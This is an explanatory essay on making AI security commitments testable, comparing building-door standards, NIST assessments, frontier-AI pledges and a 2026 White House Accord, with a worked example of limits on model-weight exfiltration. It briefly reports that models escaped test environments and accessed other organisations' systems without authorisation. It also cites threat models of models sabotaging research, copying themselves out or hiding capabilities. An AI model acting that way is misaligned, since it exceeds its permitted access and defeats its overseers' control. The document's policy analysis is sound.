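# Turning high-level security principles into testable requirements in voluntary AI safety frameworks

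## Principles, requirements, controls and tests

Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have made voluntary public commitments about security. A company may promise to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, or to keep internal controls over its systems. These promises are hard to check because they are general. "Protect the weights" does not specify what a company must do, so it is unclear what would count as breaking the promise. One remedy is a separate technical guide that turns the general promise into specific measures and, in the stronger cases, into tests. House builders, lock makers and government agencies already work this way, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

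### From "keep the building secure" to a verdict

A **principle** is a general statement of a security aim, such as "keep the building secure", that leaves open how to meet it. Requirement Q1 of England's Building Regulations, which applies to new homes, is worded as a principle despite its official name: "Reasonable provision must be made to resist unauthorised access". This wording leaves unclear whether a cheap lock is enough or a steel door is required.

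The UK government's *Approved Document Q* (2015), the official guidance on Q1, narrows the aim by specifying an attacker, the "casual or opportunist burglar", and the parts of the house that matter, the easily accessible doors and windows. It defines a doorway as easily accessible if any part of it is within two metres vertically of the ground or an access balcony. The result is a **requirement**, a statement of what a named party must do or achieve that is precise enough for someone to judge whether it has been met. A builder who follows the guidance fits every easily accessible doorway into the home with a door that can resist such a burglar.

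NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, advises anyone who specifies a barrier to decide first how many attackers to expect, how skilled they are and what tools they will bring. It also advises assuming that in most situations the attackers will eventually get through, so the barrier serves to delay them. The length of the delay depends on the attacker, and a door that delays an opportunist for three minutes may hardly delay a crew with power tools.

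A **control** is a technical, physical or organisational countermeasure that helps meet a requirement. Here, the control is the door with its frame, lock and hinges. The guidance gives a full specification for one such door, with timber of at least 600 kilograms per cubic metre, rails at least 44 millimetres thick and panels at least 15 millimetres thick. A builder can instead buy a door whose design has passed a test and leave the timber thickness to the manufacturer.

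The test follows an **assessment procedure**, the written steps, evidence and pass criteria by which an assessor judges a control. For doors, the guidance points first to PAS 24, a British Standards Institution specification titled *Enhanced security performance requirements for doorsets and windows in the UK* (2024). The specification follows a house rule that a requirement should take the form "When tested as described in Annex A, the product shall ...", so that only a product capable of passing the test conforms. The annexes then list the permitted tools, the loads and the points of impact.

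The guidance also accepts doors rated under a rival scheme, BRE Global's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1175* (2020), which shows how precisely "secure" can be defined. Each rating combines a letter from A to H for the tool kit and a number from 1 to 20 for the minutes that the product must resist attack. The rating that the guidance requires for a front door corresponds to B3 in this scheme, which means resisting one person with tool kit B for three minutes. The clock runs only while the attacker is using a tool on the product, and it stops for rests and changes of tool.

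The test report is the **evidence**, and pass or fail is the **verdict**. Evidence can stop matching the product it describes. The UK government's guidance warns that small differences in construction can change a door's performance considerably, and that test evidence becomes unreliable when details are lost as it passes between organisations. BRE Global addresses this by continuing to check products after they first pass. A manufacturer that wants certification accepts periodic audits and signs a contract to correct faults.

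### The same steps in a computer system

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, treats requirements as the obligations and protection needs that fall on an organisation. Controls are the safeguards it selects to satisfy them.

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) is NIST's manual for checking outside organisations that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. One of its procedures covers privileged accounts, which are logins with administrator powers. It requires the assessor to determine whether the organisation has defined which staff or roles may hold such accounts, whether only those people hold them, and whether the holders switch to an ordinary account for ordinary work. The assessor can *examine* documents and records, such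 as the list of administrators and the system's logs, *interview* the administrators, or *test* the mechanism by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. The finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and an assessor who could not obtain enough information may also return "other than satisfied".

This procedure lets the organisation decide who may hold a privileged account, which NIST calls an organisation-defined parameter. One firm could name three people and another its whole engineering department, and an assessor could find both satisfied. NIST notes that the values can also come from laws, regulations or standards. Outsiders can compare two AI firms' assessment results only if someone other than the firms set the values.

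### Why authors write principles, and what that costs

If tests can be so exact, why would anyone publish a bare principle?

Principles can stay the same while tests change. Burglars change their methods, and the tests have to keep up. BSI's 2022 revision of PAS 24 added widely available tools to the tests, and an amendment followed in 2024. According to the trade outlet Windows Active, the amendment added four new tools for testing locks, especially to cover thermal attacks. Q1 could stay the same because the guidance lets builders use a newer version of a listed standard as long as it still addresses the requirement.

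Principles also fit many kinds of firms. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code with 13 principles, covers any business that creates or deploys AI systems, whether the models are proprietary or open-source. A rule that model weights must never leave an isolated machine would make no sense for a developer that publishes its weights.

Principles are also easier to agree on than specific controls. When the UK government consulted on the code, support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. A proposal for particular controls, with numbers and deadlines, would probably have received less support. Respondents also repeatedly asked for more detail on how to implement the code, according to the government's *Government response on cyber security for AI*, so the government wrote an implementation guide.

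Compliance with the code can mean different things at different firms. Under the code, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where model weights could be confidential. The code defines "shall" as marking a requirement, but developers decide which protections are "proportionate". One firm might encrypt its weights, limit access to a dozen named engineers and log every access. Another might judge theft unlikely and keep its weights in ordinary company storage behind a password. Both could truthfully claim compliance, so a customer couldn't tell from their claims whose weights are easier to steal.

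Passing a precise test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. BSI's PAS 24, for example, excludes deliberate glass breaking, lock picking with locksmiths' tools and attacks on a door's electrical controls. In a trade-press opinion piece, Richard Hilson makes a similar complaint about LPS 1175. He objects that it tests products against fixed tool kits, while criminals can now buy professional-grade battery-powered cutters for less than £200. The same concern applies to any fixed test. The Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* also note that forced-entry standards around the world differ in their methods, tools and classifications, so describing a product as "tested" means little without naming the test.

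### The two-layer arrangement

A two-layer arrangement is meant to combine the benefits of both. The upper document holds the principles and seldom changes, while the technical guide below it holds the detail, which its maintainers can revise faster. In the building example, Q1 is the upper layer, and the guidance with its listed standards is the lower one.

Firms that have spent money on meeting a guide do not want it to change every month, which limits how fast it can be revised. NIST revises its controls as threats and technologies change, but it puts proposed changes through public review, citing the need for stability. The layers may also change together. The UK government (2025) has said it will update both its AI code and the guide so that they mirror a planned standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

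Lower documents differ a great deal in strength, and the name "guide" hides the difference.

- **A guide that only gives examples.** The British implementation guide for AI is of this kind. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes it as a set of scenarios, such as an organisation that uses a publicly available language model through another company's interface, with practical ways to meet the code in each. This helps a firm that wants to comply. It gives an assessor little to hold against a firm that does something else and calls it equivalent.
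- **A guide that specifies controls.** The timber door is a case of this, and so is NIST's catalogue. An inspector with a ruler can establish whether the rails are 44 millimetres thick. Whether a door of that thickness stops a burglar is another matter, and on that the inspector has to trust whoever wrote the guide.
- **A guide that also specifies tests.** PAS 24 does this for doors. For computer systems NIST has a companion volume to its catalogue, which NIST (2022) describes as a set of procedures to verify that the controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired outcomes.

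Strength in this sense is separate from obligation, so a guide full of tests can still be optional. Following the guidance on Q1 creates a presumption of compliance but does not guarantee it, and a builder may satisfy Q1 in some other way.

### What frontier developers protect, and from whom

A frontier developer has to protect its model weights, training code, training data and the internal tools its staff use to build and run models. The weights get the most attention because a copy is enough to run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and points out that a thief acquires the model's abilities without doing any of the research. The thief can also remove all of the model's restrictions, which is not possible by prompting the public product. An earlier policy of the developer Anthropic, quoted in *Evaluating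 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes a far stronger attacker, a state-backed operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It also counts the models themselves as a possible insider threat, since a model with aims its developers did not intend might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Many defences against states would also help against such models, though the 2026 revision contains none specific to them.

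Because attackers differ so widely, a promise of security means little unless it names the attackers it covers, and it also needs a testable level of protection against them. Anthropic's policy named its attackers and aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* nonetheless faults the company for giving only a vague estimate of the resources to devote to containment instead of a measurable threshold.

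### Four questions

Frameworks differ in what they require, how those requirements are tested, who tests them, and what happens after a failure.

The front door of a new English home must resist an opportunist burglar, and the test is PAS 24 or an equivalent. Accredited laboratories have the expertise to run it, and if the building work falls short of the regulations, the owner may receive an enforcement notice. Other tests allow a wider choice of assessor. Independent auditors, a system's own developers or the organisation's own security staff may carry out Ross and Pillitteri's procedures. The same written test can therefore support either an outsider's finding or a self-attestation, which is a company's own signed statement that it meets the requirement.

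The British AI code is much less specific about the confidentiality of model weights. It requires "proportionate" protections and calls for security testing before release, but it does not define a pass for those tests. It recommends independent testers but does not require them. Because the code is voluntary, it sets no penalty for failure.

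## What voluntary frontier AI commitments ask for and leave open

Since 2023, frontier developers have signed some security commitments jointly, at the invitation of a government, and written others themselves as company policy. The most recent joint text, the White House accord of September 2026, fits on one page. Some of the older texts are more detailed, but none comes with a complete set of tests.

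### The promises of 2023 and 2024

President Biden brokered the first set of commitments in July and September 2023, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Seven companies signed in July, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats (theft or sabotage by a company's own staff) to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. They also agreed to limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it, run an insider-threat detection programme and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

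An assessor could test the rule on access by checking each account that can read the weights against its holder's job, and could find against the company if a marketing manager had access. However, the company decides whose job requires access. The commitment to "invest" is far weaker, because any spending would satisfy it. The signatories named nobody to check their security and agreed to no penalty.

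At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a **frontier safety framework**, a developer's own policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them, including through robust security controls for unreleased model weights. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

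Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by February 2025. But the Seoul text left companies to draft their own security requirements, so the strength of the promise depended on what each company wrote. Companies also agreed to explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by explaining that outsiders take no part.

### What the developers wrote for themselves

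Developers revise their frameworks often, so a finding about compliance has to name the version. The versions described here date from 2025.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, since replaced, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers". For models that needed this protection, it expected to audit a sample of its controls and have independent experts try to break in, but it set no passing score. Some of the controls were easy to test. When Anthropic first applied this tier of protection, to Claude Opus 4, it reported more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are very large files, the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. An assessor could test it by trying to send out a large file and timing the transfer.

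Shortly before it applied the tier, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers the tier had to withstand. The new version left out "sophisticated insiders", roughly employees who already have access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since such insiders are among the hardest attackers to stop. But a company that writes its own requirement can lower it just before it takes effect, and an auditor who arrived a week later would have found the company compliant.

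OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sorted dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. It listed many security controls for models at the High level, such as access management, monitoring and regular third-party audits, which those models needed to have. An internal advisory group judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership made the final decision. OpenAI had not yet specified any controls for the Critical level, and it promised to halt development of any such model until it had. The framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An assessor would therefore need to know what competitors had done to determine which requirements applied to OpenAI.

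Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 tied its capability thresholds to levels on a protection scale developed by RAND, an American research institute. An outside scale helps because two companies that cite the same level can at least be talking about the same attacker. However, the framework only recommended protection "generally aligned" with these levels and contained no procedure for checking the alignment.

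### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to a requirement than any of these commitments. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to write down a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including non-state outsiders and the company's own insiders. They must then put in place measures that meet the goal.

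An annex breaks this down into objectives, each with specific measures. To protect unreleased weights, for example, a company should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep a register of every device and location that holds them. An assessor could check both measures by reading the encryption settings and searching the company's storage for copies missing from the register. Other objectives cover the software staff use to access the weights, insider threats, and assurance, which includes outside security reviews.

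A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, much as a builder in England may install a different kind of front door. The builder can use the PAS 24 test to show that the new door is as secure as the old one. The code has no equivalent test for substitute measures, so the company and the regulator have to argue over whether a substitute is adequate.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers come from the EU's AI Act, and a provider that breaches the Act can face a fine. The other texts have no comparable legal backing.

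### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's chief executive Lisa Su attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

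The signing followed a run of incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments. The Accord is mostly about models doing things their developers did not intend. Its four layers of "controls and audits" do not mention theft of model weights, so a company could lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service and still comply with the wording of all four. The 2023 promise is therefore stricter on this point.

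In the first layer, companies promise "robust internal controls" that monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Companies must also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, a single break-in would breach this commitment. A year without a reported break-in would not prove that a company had met it, because it could mean that the controls work, that nobody gave the model an opportunity, or that nobody noticed.

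The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" and sees that problems get fixed. An assessor could ask for the names of the team's members, its list of problems and the date it closed each one. The phrase "as intended" is harder to test, because the company decides what each control is meant to do. If a developer decides to log one in ten of the network connections its models make, and does so, the control operates as intended even though it leaves 90% of connections unlogged.

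The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. The phrase "as intended" causes the same problem here. The assessor can report that a weak control works as designed, but the Accord gives them no grounds to call the design too weak.

The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, and that companies need not publish the audit reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* likewise notes that there is no common auditor or single testing methodology. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. One of her examples is an evaluator who helped design the controls under review, agrees to a narrow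 scope and then issues a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for assessors, but the National Law Review describes the same gap.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors, and it ensures that the company fixes the problems they find. Minutes would show whether the committee met and which reports it received. The National Law Review supports raising safety problems outside the technology department, since a company may have large financial reasons to release a model before solving them. But the Accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem, so the committee may meet its obligations even if it reads the report and still approves the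 release.

The agreement carries no penalty for violations, and no federal agency supervises it. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump also praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

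#### The promise to write standards together

The Accord provides for a lower layer in one sentence, in which the companies agree to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". If they do this, they could produce a technical guide like PAS 24 for doors. The sentence sets no deadline and leaves open who drafts the standards, whether the companies must publish them, and what happens if the six companies disagree.

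Joint drafting also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Cautious company lawyers might keep any common standard general, since a vague text commits nobody to a joint restriction on output, but that would defeat the purpose of having a guide.

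The government could write the technical layer instead, but outsiders would need to be able to read it, because customers cannot hold a company to a test they have never seen. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The title of Nolan's (2026) report on the meeting, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, suggests that outsiders cannot read those rules.

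Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that the Accord "is a start". The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If lawmakers codified the present wording, the steps would become compulsory but remain as hard to test.

### The dates set in December

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which called the dates official deadlines for central goals of a "nonbinding accord".

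By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). By the same date, the companies are to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls". This wording comes from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, whose *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the passage most fully. The controls are to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways".

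Two further deadlines fall on 31 January 2027. The companies committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by then. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that day to review compliance with the Accord. Because the meeting date is only an aim, a company whose committee first meets in March has arguably not breached the Accord.

These dates are the first part of the Accord that an outsider can catch a company missing, for example by checking whether it has an auditor under contract on December 31. They also make the missing test method a practical problem that particular people have to deal with within weeks, rather than just a complaint about drafting.

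If a developer signs a contract with an assessment firm on 30 December, the two must agree on what the firm will examine and what would count as a failure. The minimum standards are not due for another month, and the technical controls may not exist yet either, because the roadmap need only contain a timeline for them. The firm can wait, bring its own criteria, or use whatever the client has drafted. Audits by different firms could therefore easily differ in what they examine and what they count as a failure.

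The board committee has even less evidence to review. If a company finishes its minimum standards on 31 January and the committee meets that day, nobody will have had time to test anything against them. The directors could confirm that a team exists and that an auditor has a contract, but they could not learn whether the controls work unless the auditor had already tested them against other criteria.

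The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum shared by all six companies or a separate minimum that each company sets for itself. A shared minimum would require the companies to agree on a common text within about two months of the December meeting, with antitrust lawyers present. Separate minimums would be easier to achieve but would leave customers unable to compare the companies. The word "internal" suggests separate minimums, but the published quotations do not settle the question.

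The auditor's job also changed between the two texts. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls operate as intended. Under the December statement, the auditor will "monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous observation of the model itself. These jobs may need different people, because someone who is good at checking whether staff follow an access procedure may not know how to tell if a model is hiding what it can do.

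The government has a deadline as well. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which, according to Crowell & Moring, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February, the day after the last of the companies' deadlines for writing a minimum standard. The group's members could use the report to say what such a standard should contain.

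### How well companies kept their earlier promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the 2023 commitments into a scoring rubric and applied it to the public disclosures of all 16 signatories. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. For model weight security, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

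The eleven companies scored zero because the researchers found no public evidence that earned a point. Some may tightly restrict access to their weights without saying so, and they have some reason for silence, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Others may have had nothing to report. Neither the researchers nor a customer reading the same web pages can tell these two groups apart.

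The low score is therefore better evidence of how the promise was worded than of how secure the companies are. The 2023 text did not specify what companies should disclose, so each could say as little as it liked. A better commitment would have committed them to publishing a few facts of little use to an attacker, such as which standard they follow, when they last had an outside test and whether they passed. An auditor with access to the systems could then examine the details in private.

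*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve written frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the quality of the documents, so they don't show whether a company follows its framework or how good its security is. Still, a framework without measurable thresholds gives an auditor little to check, so a low score makes it harder to judge the company's conduct later.

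### Is the vagueness a defect?

There is a reasonable case for leaving these texts general. The National Law Review argues that a requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful much longer than a rule on exactly how to build a model. Developers also know things about their technology that regulators don't, so a detailed government rule could lock in the wrong measure. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

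Recent history gives this view some support. The 2023 security promise aimed to protect weights from outsiders and disloyal staff. Three years later, the Accord's signatories were mainly worried about models that break into other people's systems. A detailed guide written in 2023 would probably have been little help with that problem, and companies might have spent their effort complying with the guide.

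The opposing worry is that a general promise lets a company claim compliance whatever it does. A developer with a two-person internal team, a friendly auditor and a board committee that meets once a year could truthfully claim to have all the Accord's later layers in place, as could a developer that spends a hundred times as much. Some critics would give up on voluntary promises altogether. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, says that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks.

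The need for flexibility is a good reason to let developers choose their own controls, but a much weaker reason to leave the test open. LPS 1175 does not specify what a door is made of, so a manufacturer can change the steel every year as long as the door still holds for the required three minutes. An AI standard could likewise let a developer isolate its test environments however it likes, then have an assessor try to connect to the internet from inside one and fail the developer if the connection succeeds.

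This works less well for alignment. An assessor can test a network connection in an afternoon, but people still disagree about what would show that a monitoring system catches a model with unwanted aims. For that part of the Accord, a first standard may not reasonably be able to require more than publishing the method and results. Access to weights, isolation of test environments and the time taken to fix known faults are much easier to specify, and uncertainty about alignment doesn't justify leaving them vague.

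| Text | Security duty | Stated test | Tester | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights | None | None named | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework that covers security controls for unreleased weights | Publication by February 2025, but no test of the controls | None required | None for weak security; a company promises to hold back a model above its risk thresholds |
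| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 (since replaced) | Protect weights against most attackers, with sophisticated insiders left out | Sample audits and attempted break-ins, without a pass mark | Company staff and independent experts | The company restricts its own model |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Apply listed security controls to models at the High level | A list of controls, without a pass mark | Internal advisory group and third-party auditors | The company holds back its own model |
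| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Follow a recommended protection level for each capability threshold | Reference to RAND's scale, without a procedure | None named for security | Left to the company |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Name the attackers, then meet the annexed objectives | Some measurable controls, but no test for substitutes | The company and outside reviewers, with the EU as regulator | Possible fine under the AI Act |
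| White House Accord, September 2026 | Monitor models and prevent unintended access to systems; no duty on theft of weights | None beyond "operating as intended" | Internal team and an external auditor of the company's choice | None |
| December 2026 milestones | Team, auditor and roadmap by 31 December; minimum standards and, as an aim, board review by 31 January | The dates themselves | None named | None announced |

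## How a principle becomes a requirement that can be failed

The British code's call for "proportionate" protection of confidential model weights is now provision 5.2.1-4.2 of a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). The provision also covers training data. ETSI leaves conformance assessment, a check of whether someone meets the standard, to a companion specification.

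ETSI also publishes a guide with examples for each provision. For this one, it refers readers back to its advice on sensitive data, which is to encrypt the data, restrict access by job role and set up alerts for unusual use. The advice is sensible, but it sets no numerical threshold that a developer could fail to meet. In a nearby example about limiting how often customers can query a model, the guide suggests "X requests per minute per user" and leaves the developer to fill in X.

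In *New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) describe existing guidelines as "often very high-level" and want ones that people can assess consistently. They propose that an organisation start from a particular use of AI, assess its risks, choose and adjust controls, and look for gaps in what it already has. To reach a pass-or-fail verdict, someone also has to take responsibility for each control, write the test, define a failure and record the remaining risk.

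This example applies these steps to a hypothetical developer, and all the numbers are invented. The developer's model weights fill a 1-terabyte file, and the servers that hold them have a 10-gigabit-per-second connection to the outside world.

### What to protect, and from whom

The developer first has to list what it is protecting. Besides the main file of weights, there may be copies saved during training, a backup in another building and a copy that a research team put on its own machines. A separate provision in ETSI's standard requires an inventory of assets. Without one, a developer may guard the main file well but lose the research team's copy.

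Next, the developer names the attacker. RAND's report on securing model weights covers a range of attackers. Encrypting the disks protects the weights from a burglar who steals a disk, but not from someone logged in as an engineer whose account decrypts the file automatically. Until the developer picks an attacker, an assessor can't tell whether encryption is enough. In the example, the attacker is a criminal group that has stolen an employee's login and can stay in the company's network for months. The group has no accomplice inside the company and can't enter the building.

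The developer can now state its security objective. Security staff must be able to notice and stop the group before it sends a complete copy of the weights out over the network. In the developer's last exercise, staff took 30 days to find a hired intruder who avoided setting off alarms. To leave a wide margin, the developer decides that a theft must take at least 90 days.

If the developer had bought equipment without first setting the objective, it might have limited the connection to 1 gigabit per second and truthfully reported that it had a limit. At that rate, an attacker could still copy all the weights in a little over two hours.

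### Controls, owners and numbers

The developer chooses to restrict who can read the weights, log every attempt to read them, and limit how fast data can leave the servers. The last control matters most if the group gets past the other two. If the developer chose no controls, the objective would give engineers nothing specific to build, and an assessor would have little to inspect unless a theft occurred.

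Real developers use similar measures. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" when it announced them. It also reported that introducing them had the side benefit of forcing the company to work out how data was leaving its internal systems.

Each control needs an owner. ETSI makes developers responsible for protecting weights, and "System Operators", the organisations that deploy and maintain AI systems, responsible for logging what systems and users do. One company can be both, but if a developer has a partner run its model, each may assume that the other is logging access to the weights. In the example, the developer runs its own servers. Its head of infrastructure is responsible for access and the data limit, and its head of security for the logs, so the people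 who run the servers don't also control the record of what happened on them.

The developer then has to set each requirement's scope (which systems it covers) and parameters (the values left blank). One NIST control, reprinted in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, requires organisations to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from a system, and to test for it at a frequency they define, which could be once every ten years. Gouvernement du Québec's *Prévention de l’exfiltration* (2026) sets that frequency as "annually or after any significant change". A control for suppliers, reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires a test at least every 12 months and includes both authorised and covert channels in its scope.

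For the data limit, the value follows from the objective. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and the time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 10 gigabits a second, 8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
- At 1 megabit a second, 8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A limit of 1 megabit a second therefore narrowly meets the 90-day objective. The limit has to apply to all connections combined, because ten connections limited to 1 megabit a second each could transfer the file out in about nine days.

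The limit also restricts the developer's own work. It allows about 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is nearly two billion words of plain English text but only about five hours of high-definition video. The developer could no longer send its weights to a second data centre over the network and would have to move them on encrypted drives. The *SL5 Standard*, which has its own data-rate control, notes that the approach depends on models being much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

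### Three requirements, and how to fail them

The first requirement covers access:

> The head of infrastructure shall ensure that only the 12 people on the approved list can read the weight files, and only after a second person on the list approves.

The assessor takes a list of every account that can read the files directly from the servers and compares it with the 12 names. The assessor then tries to open a file using the account of an engineer who isn't one of the 12, and asks one of the 12 to try without a second person's approval. The developer passes if the lists match and the servers block both attempts.

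The developer can fail even if the servers reject both attempts. For example, the list might include a thirteenth account that makes the nightly backup and can read every file without approval, with its password in a document that 40 engineers can open. The developer would then fail even if none of those engineers had ever used the account.

The second covers logging:

> The head of security shall ensure that every attempt to read the weight files appears within five minutes in a log that server administrators cannot change, and that someone responds within 30 minutes to any attempt from an unapproved account.

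Over a week, the assessor makes 20 attempts at unannounced times, five of them from an unapproved account, and compares their notes with the log. The assessor also asks a server administrator to try to delete an entry. The developer passes only if all 20 attempts appear in the log on time, each of the five attempts from the unapproved account gets a response within 30 minutes, and the administrator is unable to delete the entry.

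The developer might fail this test because an alert raised late on Sunday night went unread until Monday morning. The logging software worked, but nobody was monitoring it. Because the pass mark was written down before the test, managers can't renegotiate it afterwards, even if they feel that four prompt responses out of five is close enough.

The third covers the outbound data rate:

> The head of infrastructure shall ensure that the servers that hold the weights send out no more than 1 megabit per second in total across all network connections.

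To test the limit of 1 megabit a second, the assessor puts a large dummy file on the servers and tries to send it out through every connection at once for an hour. The file contains random data because a file that compresses well could appear to leave faster than the limit allows. At the limit, 450 megabytes can leave in an hour, so the developer fails if the assessor receives more than that.

Suppose 450 megabytes arrive through the main connection and another 3 gigabytes through a link that a supplier installed for remote repairs. The combined rate is about 7.7 megabits a second, fast enough to steal the whole file in 12 days. Security staff took 30 days to find the previous intruder, so the developer has failed its objective as well as the test.

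Without a written procedure, a second assessor might have tried only the main connection and passed the same developer. ETSI has dealt with this problem before, in its standard for internet-connected consumer devices. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'*, that standard gives manufacturers freedom in how they protect their products, while a separate specification sets out how to assess them. Germany's federal cyber security office credits the specification with making test results comparable.

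NIST breaks controls down further into "determination statements" that an assessor can judge one at a time. The logging requirement would become separate statements on whether the log is complete, recorded promptly and protected from changes, and whether anyone responds to alerts. The developer in the example would fail only the last, so it would know to fix its weekend rota, not its software. Customers can also set how rigorous an assessment should be, which NIST describes in terms of depth and coverage. An assessor may follow the same written steps to test one server out of 500 or all of them, but the results support very different claims.

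The evidence has to match the system under test. For the data limit, the evidence is the portion of the dummy file that arrived outside, the times it arrived, and a record of the connections the assessor used. A screenshot of the limit's settings from before the last network upgrade would not be enough.

### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the developer removes the maintenance link and passes. The assessor has shown that, on the day of the test, no connection the assessor tried could move the dummy file off those servers faster than 1 megabit a second. A thief limited to those connections would need about 93 days to take the whole file.

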